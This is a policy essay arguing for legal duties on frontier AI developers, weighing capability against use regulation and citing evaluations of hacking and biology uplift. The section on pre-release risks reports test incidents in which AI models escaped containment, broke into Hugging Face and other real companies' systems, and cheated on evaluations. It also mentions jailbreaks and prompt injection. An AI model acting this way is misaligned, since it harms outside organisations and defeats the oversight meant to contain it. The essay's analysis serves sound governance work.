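# The Case for Placing Obligations on Developers of Frontier General-Purpose AI Models

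## Who builds, adapts and uses a frontier model, and what can be asked of its developer

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data so that it can do many tasks and other firms can build it into many products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted only five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

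Governments have mostly dealt with new technologies by regulating how people use them. Since about 2023, some researchers and legislators have argued that frontier developers should also have legal duties of their own, regardless of what anyone later does with their models. Whether they are right depends partly on who can see and change what at each stage of a model's life.

The terminology varies. Scholars often call a general-purpose model a "foundation model". President Biden's executive order on AI used "dual-use foundation model" for the most advanced ones, and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats these terms as attempts to name a similar class but warns that they are not synonyms.

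### One model, from training to user

The developer starts with a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and computing power that it usually gets from one of a few big cloud companies. The model starts as a huge array of roughly random numbers, called weights. As Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a learning algorithm repeatedly feeds in a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. No engineer writes the weights, and nobody can tell what the finished model will be able to do simply by reading them. The developer controls almost everything at this stage except the supply of chips and computing power.

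After its initial training, a model can continue a text and do little else. Further training makes it useful. The developer may show it examples of good answers, or give it mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct ones. Ramakrishnan credits the use of checkable problems with most of the recent gains in mathematics and coding. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. The model's abilities keep growing after training stops. It does better with more computation while it answers, with access to tools such as a web browser, or as one of several models working together, and customers can arrange some of this themselves.

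Developers then deploy many frontier models internally, which means using them in-house before or without public release, chiefly to speed up AI research and to test and monitor other models. At this stage, only the developer has any control over the model, but others are also at risk. Ramakrishnan reports that an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment in 2026 and hacked into another company's database.

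Developers choose how much control over a model to give up when they release it. With paid access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests through a website or programming interface. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, check who its customers are, correct flaws discovered later, or cut someone off. These safeguards are imperfect, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained weights. Someone with modest technical skill can remove its safety training, and the developer can neither see this nor recall the copies. But open weights also let outside researchers study the model's workings and smaller firms build on it freely. Some releases fall between the two. Anthropic gave one powerful recent model first to selected parties,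 including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model, but without the developer's consent.

A deployer is a business or public body that builds a model into a product or uses it in its own work. "Downstream" covers everyone who adapts, sells or uses a model after its developer has made it available. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that receives a copy of a model's weights and trains the model further to diagnose rare diseases. The university picks the medical data and can decide which patients the system is used for and whether a doctor checks its answers. If careless training leads to a wrong diagnosis, Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the original developer pay, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. Most deployers have less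 control than the university. They write standing instructions for the model, connect it to their data, and decide who may use it. Users control only their requests, but they can use those to commit fraud and sometimes to get around the model's safeguards.

Many regulatory texts already follow this division of control. According to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), they tend to have providers disclose, test, document and hold back releases, and to have deployers organise oversight, monitor use and keep evidence. The paper defends the duties on providers but warns policymakers against treating them as a full substitute for the duties on deployers.

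### The duties, from light to heavy

A developer's obligations could range from filling in a short form to getting permission before releasing its product. The lightest kind is a transparency duty, a legal duty to publish information or report it to a government, though some transparency duties demand much more than others. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) accepts a short version, in which developers would state who built the model, when it came out, what period its training data cover, what it is for, which languages it supports and on what terms people may use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a much more demanding version, with regular reports on training, safety tests, high-stakes internal deployments and any dangerous capability that has plausibly emerged. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm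 if someone used it or the model acted on it, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

Incident reporting comes next: the developer must tell a regulator when something has gone wrong, for instance an accident above a set severity.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the case for developer duties, proposes that developers test each frontier model during training and immediately after it, both for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what people intend. The results would determine whether and how the model is released. At one extreme, a chatbot that can answer school biology questions would need no special restriction. At the other, a developer should not deploy, and should consider deleting, an assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture. The paper counts only marginal risk, which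 is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. For example, a model that repeats instructions for a weapon adds little risk if those instructions are already easy to find.

Security duties require the developer to guard the weights against theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to consider more than the weights, because a rival state could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, without accessing a model.

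In an outside audit, someone other than the developer checks the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that legislators could add audits to the transparency rules they already have, and raises the awkward question of which standards auditors should apply besides existing regulations and the company's own policies. Some people would reward audited companies with a safe harbour, which is legal protection for meeting stated conditions. The paper doesn't settle whether to do this, but says that giving broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would make things worse for almost everyone.

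Under a licensing regime, a developer may not release a model until a regulator agrees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on American regulation of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, and proposes that developers argue that a model is safe to release before they begin developing it. Anderljung and colleagues also considered licensing development, because a model can be stolen before release and internal use blurs the line between development and deployment. They noted that experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing. Still, they wanted licences only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. Something like licensing may since have emerged without a statute. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*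 that the Trump administration is regularly preventing frontier releases on criteria it has not specified.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under negligence, a developer pays if it caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A completely general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay, which Ramakrishnan finds implausible. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if a court found it had been careless.

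Liability ranks among the heaviest obligations because a single judgment could ruin a company. But it fits the ranking badly, because a developer whose models never hurt anyone pays nothing, and because negligence in the United States needs no new law. Ramakrishnan describes negligence as the only form of tort liability (liability for wrongful injury) that clearly applies to AI developers already.

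The more useful division is between duties that apply before harm and duties that apply after it. Rules on disclosure, testing, security, audit or licensing apply before harm, so a regulator can fine a developer for a breach that hurt nobody. Liability applies only after someone has been harmed. Incident reporting falls into both groups, because an incident triggers it but its purpose is to prevent the next one. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability at length but thinks liability alone is inadequate and urges regulation before harm as well. Courts would remain a backstop, because regulators may lack expertise or fall under the influence of the industry they supervise.

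Any such law also has to identify the companies it binds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats matching obligations to companies as the basic design problem. Legislators have mostly relied on compute thresholds, under which a legal duty applies when the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), exceeds a set amount.

### Where the case came from

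The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues listed 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not mean that an author endorsed every claim. At the time, much existing and proposed regulation focused on the settings in which people use AI, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argued that such rules would not fully solve three problems posed by frontier models.

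Capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills can improve quite suddenly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. It acknowledges that researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but its case also rests on the abilities that users keep finding after the developer missed them. For example, asking a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers considerably.

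A second problem is that developers find it hard to prevent misuse of a deployed model. Users find phrasings that get past its refusals, and attackers can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant then reads and follows. The same ability can also serve good and bad ends, since a model that writes a company's internal announcements can write propaganda. Anderljung and colleagues accept that whether an output does harm may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development, a significant concession that people who would rather regulate uses can build on.

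The remaining problem is that models spread. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can make one. Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. People can also copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Stanford group spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT this way, although later research found that the copy fell short of the original.

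Each problem makes the others worse. A developer may release a model without knowing about one of its capabilities, and by the time somebody discovers it, criminals or hostile governments may have copies. The paper therefore concludes that regulation should start during development. Much of this argument was a forecast, since in the paper's assessment the models then in use did not have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. The forecast has since gained some support. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. But fast copying also weakens the paper's case, because if frontier capabilities spread quickly enough, supervising the original developers will not contain them.

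The British government stated the opposing view in 2022: "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this position through several years of British policy. In the United States, Perault (2025) wrote for a16z in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that "policy should focus on how AI is used, not how AI is built". The essay compares AI to a hammer: someone who injures another person with one answers for it in court, but no special body of law dictates how to make hammers. Legislators likewise did not regulate the technical protocols beneath the internet, but held the people and companies using them to account. Perault adds that rules on building models would hurt startups, which cannot afford the lawyers that large companies can.

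This view has influence. AI Central's newsletter article *Free to Build* (2026) finds it in a White House order and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, both from June 2026. That finding is hard to reconcile with what Americans for Responsible Innovation says about blocked releases. Supporters of this view have also made some concessions. a16z's later roadmap would place a very light duty on developers by requiring the short list of model facts, and it would have a federal office test models for national security dangers.

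Anderljung and colleagues reply that rules for identifiable users in a few sensitive sectors will miss the people most likely to do serious harm, because terrorists and hostile states do not submit to regulators. Perault would presumably answer that these actors' conduct is already illegal. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether punishment comes soon enough than about who deserves it.

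The case for developer duties is really five arguments:

- Some danger lies in what a model can do, so rules about particular uses will miss it.
- Some harm can happen before release, when there is no deployer or outside user to regulate.
- The developer is often the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.
- Only the developer has much of the information that anyone would need to judge the risk.
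- Frontier developers are few enough to be a chokepoint, a stage that an activity must pass through and that few parties control, so that rules applied there reach the whole activity.

Each of these arguments could succeed or fail independently of the others. If a hundred companies could train frontier models next year, there would no longer be a chokepoint, but each company would still know things about its own model that nobody else did. The arguments also don't all support the same duties. For example, a developer's private knowledge is a reason to make it disclose what it knows, but is not by itself a reason to make it pay.

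## Whether danger lies in what a model can do or in how it is used

Rules about uses of AI can apply only once somebody has put a model to use. The capability argument holds that for a few abilities this is too late. It runs as follows:

1. Some abilities would lead to severe harm in almost any hands. The standard example is a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen.
2. The developer creates these abilities when it trains the model, and every product built on the model inherits them.
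3. Rules about particular uses bind deployers and users, and the people most likely to do severe harm will ignore them.
4. Therefore the developer should have duties that attach to the model itself, whatever products it ends up in.

Few people dispute that training creates most of a model's abilities, though customers can add to them with tools and extra computation. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that nobody can see these abilities by looking at a single application, because one model serves so many purposes. European Union law already draws on this idea, which Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *Catastrophic Liability* with a system that evaluates job candidates. The EU's AI Act treats the system as high-risk because of what an employer uses it for, while the model underneath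 may pose a systemic risk because of what it can do. Most governments still focus on conduct. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that prohibitions address what people do with AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do.

The argument depends mostly on the phrase "in almost any hands", which is not literally true but needs to hold only statistically. A vaccine laboratory could keep the pathogen model for years and hurt nobody, but if enough people have the model, a few will try to cause mass harm with it, and a few may be enough. Anderljung and colleagues accordingly confined their 2023 proposal to severe dangers, such as letting a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks or evading human control. They also left out narrow tools, however dangerous. Researchers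 once set a drug-discovery system to look for highly toxic molecules, and it proposed over 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws would suit such systems, because the harm would be intended or at least foreseen.

### Estimating the added harm

A rough expression helps to locate the disagreement. The harm that a model's release adds is about

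*people with access × share who try × rise in their chance of success × damage per success*

The rise counts only what the model adds to search engines, textbooks and older models, so this is an estimate of marginal risk.

The numbers below are invented.

| | People with access | Share who try | Rise in chance of success | Damage per success | Expected added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 100 | $10,000 | $50 million |
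| Pathogen, weak model | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | $10 trillion | $100 million |
| Pathogen, strong model | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $100 billion |

For fraud, the conditions around the model matter most. If banks held back large payments to new recipients, cutting the average loss to $1,000, the total loss would fall to $5 million with no change to the model. Even if a far better model raised the success rate from one attempt in five to every attempt, the total would reach only $800 million, under one per cent of the figure for the strong pathogen model.

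For the pathogen, only ten people try, and the expected harm depends almost entirely on how much the model helps them. Going from the weak model to the strong one multiplies it by a thousand. The $100 billion is an average of two outcomes, about a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster and about a 99% chance that nothing happens. The developer also decides how many people get access. If it gave the strong model to 1,000 people instead of 100 million, and the same share of them had bad intentions, the expected harm would fall to $1 million.

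The capability argument is complicated by the fact that no term in the expression stands for capability alone. How much a model raises someone's chance of success also depends on who is trying, what other tools they have and what defences they meet. A model could get top marks in a virology exam and still barely raise the chance of an attack, if the hard part is keeping cells alive in a dish. The expression also leaves out the benefits of the same ability and any harm a model does without being asked, which can happen even before release.

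### The objection from missing context

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against locating danger in the model. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. Narayanan and Kapoor had found that language models write persuasive phishing emails. But such an email might only tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to click on something, as honest emails often do. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model is not given. A developer therefore could not stop a model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

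Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would need to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Propaganda can also be made from true statements. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did, and a truthful model could supply the facts for such posts. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as well, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject has consented.

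Developers do run into this problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change to filters that had diverted users to a weaker model when they asked everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. The change cut such diversions by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Crude filters, which a developer can improve, may therefore have caused much of the problem, and missing context only part of it.

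Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attacks arrive, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. That is a good argument against requiring developers to make models incapable of misuse, but a much weaker one against developer duties in general, and their essay recommends several things that a law could require. They say that anyone who hosts a model should monitor and report misuse, and that red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, should give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead the red teaming, because a developer that discovers its model is good at hacking may have no way to prevent misuse and would have to admit to releasing it knowingly.

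A model's lack of context can also support the capability argument. When a model can't distinguish an honest request from a malicious one, and a mistake would cost a few thousand dollars, it makes sense to let the model answer and rely on the bank's safeguards. When a mistake could kill millions of people, the same lack of context is a reason to restrict the ability or access to it. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor more generally that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others in the product or its setting, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

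Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a legal version of the objection in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Systems that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants raise much the same worries about discrimination and due process, so one law can sensibly cover them. A general-purpose model may screen applicants too, but it also writes children's stories, drafts legal documents and produces computer code, which raise largely unrelated concerns about age-appropriate content, client confidentiality and software security. Wang and colleagues argue that any rule covering all these uses at the level of the model has to ignore the details that make each one worrying. Regulators are then left with technical properties such as the model's size or the computation used to train it, which are easy to measure but often poor indicators of harm. Wang and colleagues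 would regulate uses and impacts instead.

For most harms, it seems right to focus on how a model is used. The argument for focusing on capability still holds because it covers only a narrow class of very severe harms. For these harms, a law has a single aim, preventing mass casualties or the collapse of critical systems, and it hardly matters whether an attacker reached the model through a tutoring app or a coding assistant. Regulators can also test for the dangerous ability directly, which is better than relying on a model's size.

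This reply leaves discrimination, bad medical advice and ordinary fraud to the people who regulate uses, so anyone who wants developers to answer for those harms needs a different argument. It also makes the case for developer obligations depend on whether tests can find the abilities that could cause severe harm, which Wang and colleagues doubt. An evaluator of a hiring tool knows the tool's purpose and inputs, and can check its answers against known outcomes. An evaluator of a general-purpose model has none of this information and must guess from artificial tasks how the model will perform on real ones.

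### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, or the difficult parts of it. Evaluators start from a threat, such as an intruder taking over a company's network, and choose tasks that stand in for the hard steps. They try to test the model without its safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They give it tools and a budget, then compare its results with those of experts or of people working without AI. Anthropic used three approaches to test the biology capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Experts tried to draw dangerous help out of the model, volunteers took part in two trials of how much it improved their work, and the company ran automated tests.

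The most detailed public measurements concern hacking. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to find and exploit weaknesses in a set of self-contained systems. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them. From each model's results, it calculated the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. They did so well on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that AISI could no longer measure their limits.

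AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, in three of ten attempts.

A success like this is good evidence that a model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have stopped too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measured the effect of the budget, counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could manage from roughly two hours of expert time to 14. No model finished "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million tokens.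 Larger budgets help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit. On a set of health questions, raising the budget above the usual amount made no difference.

Test results can also exaggerate the danger. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and the model started with a foothold inside the network. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model reached its answer before concluding that it has the skill. Even a perfect test of the model would help estimate only part of one term in the expression above. To measure how much a model raises a person's chance of success, researchers have to watch people use it.

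### Software flaws and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and it reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6 per cent as real, but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. One flaw was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and the model wrote an attack on it that would let a criminal host a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

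Critics have questioned the severity ratings and the comparison with other models. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for a company that sells data on software flaws, examined the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details.

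Schneier's point bears on marginal risk because, if older models find flaws just as well, releasing Mythos Preview adds little. Anthropic says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview is better. While testing it, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. But the versions differed, and perhaps the effort did too. AISI's ranges are better evidence because different models faced the same networks, and Mythos Preview went further than any model before it. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2024 that openly released models added little risk in automated flaw-finding. That may have been true then, but it is a poor guide to today's frontier models.

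Even so, the harm this ability does depends heavily on other people. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to open-source maintainers and knew of 629 that had been fixed (Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, 2026). Some reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. But many maintainers are overstretched, and in May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Rules about models will not make volunteers write patches faster, and anyone with a similar model could exploit the flaws that remain.

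By delaying release, the developer could give the people making repairs more time. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and that it was keeping this one from the public for that reason. Only the developer could have made that choice, and it had to do so before there was any public use to regulate. Glasswing is therefore fairly strong evidence for requiring developers to test models for hacking ability and to stage the release of any that have it, but it doesn't support leaving the repairs to developers.

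### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is more mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about pathogens was already online and that the hard parts were getting materials, culturing cells and spreading the weapon. Early experiments fitted this view. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit over the internet alone, while the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans.

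Newer models help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

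In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use a language model. All of them could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

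Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though chance could explain the gap. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

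This result does not prove that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. How much such an increase matters depends on an attacker's chance of success without AI. If that chance were 1 in 100,000 and the same multiple applied to a whole attack, AI would add four chances in a million, or $400 million of expected harm using the invented numbers in the table. Nobody knows the true chance. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models have improved and the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

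Developers now judge their own models to be more dangerous than this trial suggests. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety document that accompanies the model, Anthropic placed it at CB-1 and below CB-2, but said that placing it below CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same verdict on the later Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty". These judgments are compatible with the findings of Hong and colleagues, because the models are newer, the imagined user has some training, and a company that is unsure may prefer to err towards caution.

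An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably fell short of the CB-2 threshold but found the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test of designing genetic sequences, the reviewers estimated that human participants had between two and ten times the resources the model had. AISI had found that tight budgets of this kind hide ability. Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its conclusion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the company's August 2026 report had narrowed the definition of the threshold for new biological weapons, so that it covered only replacing scarce experts and no other way a model might help.

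For now, a law that imposed heavy duties on any model above CB-2 would therefore rest on a few experts' opinions and a definition the developer can rewrite. The evidence better supports requiring developers to test their models with generous budgets, against thresholds set by someone else, and to let outsiders examine the results.

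## Risks that arise before a model is released

In 2026 several tests of models' hacking abilities went wrong, and the models broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. A law that takes effect when someone sells or uses a model could easily have missed these break-ins, because only developers and their contractors were running the tests. If the law counted testing as a use, the developer would be the only user, so the rule would in effect be an obligation on developers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a public release brings scrutiny, which often pushes companies to fix problems, and that internal use brings no such scrutiny. The paper compares AI with medicines, for which American drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing.

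The comparison is imperfect because a drug trial gives people the drug on purpose, whereas a model on its developer's servers should affect nobody outside. Anyone who makes this argument therefore has to explain how an unreleased model could harm people outside the company. Someone could steal the model. An accident during training or testing could let it reach other people's systems. It could misuse the access it is given when the company uses it internally. Or it could help the company build a successor faster, without anyone properly checking that successor.

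### Theft of the weights

An outsider could break into the servers that hold a model's weights and copy them, or an employee with access could do so. The developer may not notice, because it still has its own copy. The thief can then use the model as freely as anyone can use an open-weight one. Theft before release also leaves everyone else with no time to prepare for what the model can do.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concluded in early April that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. A leading developer still had such work to do in 2026,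 which is a reason to doubt that frontier models were already well guarded.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how, in July, the company's own models spent six days working their way into its internal systems before a security alert led staff to them. The models were trying to cheat on a test, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face describes a theft of weights, but a human intruder might also have gone undetected for six days.

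In December, it became clearer what a thief could gain from stealing an unreleased model. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that each company, while testing models it had not released, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography used to secure the internet. These weaknesses are mathematical, so software patches can't fix them, and the remedy is to move to newer standards based on different mathematics. The companies told the US government before making the announcement. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They also brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, connects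 the findings with a warning the National Security Agency issued on 2 December.

So for some time, a few people at two companies knew of weaknesses in this cryptography that the people relying on it did not know about. Even if no one had released a product, a thief could have profited from stealing the researchers' notes or a model able to find the same weaknesses again.

The episode also shows the value of testing before release, which gave defenders a head start. But two companies made such discoveries separately, and both warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Requiring these companies to secure their models will therefore probably delay discoveries by others but not prevent them.

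### Accidents during training and testing

An accident can hurt outsiders only if a model attempts something harmful, the barriers around it fail, and nobody can intervene in time. All three happened at OpenAI in 2026.

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many copies of a model, called agents, worked on separate tasks, and many were not supposed to have contact with one another or the internet. Some found ways to exchange messages and get online. An internal team saw signs of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and cybersecurity testing resumed. By 8 July the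 agents were communicating again.

The test itself encouraged cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reported. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, but OpenAI's records were needed to show that an AI test was responsible. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and said so the next day.

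Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI kept for internal research, so a rule triggered by release would not have covered it. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some private test data on Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI's customers had better protection than Hugging Face did. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Testers have good reason to remove safeguards that would hide what a model can do, but much less reason to leave the model unmonitored, because monitoring need not make it less capable.

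The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. An outside contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

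One of the three models was an internal research model. It could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after noting in its written reasoning that the target was real, but when Anthropic later restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it continued the attack in most trials. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. A further search in August found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

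In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that judgment after looking more closely. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the same evidence, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that excused carrying on. Its audits before release had given no indication of misbehaviour this severe.

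Outsiders would have learned little about these incidents on their own. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had noticed the intrusion, and the January incident went undiscovered for seven months. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Meta also reported a break-in during testing.

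These cases are not all independent evidence. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta all involved Irregular's test environments, so one contractor's mistakes could explain why these companies had similar trouble at once. The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence that models can defeat containment, because OpenAI's models got past barriers that were working as designed. Fortune (2026) reported that one of those models, which OpenAI had not released, had also escaped from test environments on other occasions, though without reaching another company.

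### Models at work inside the company

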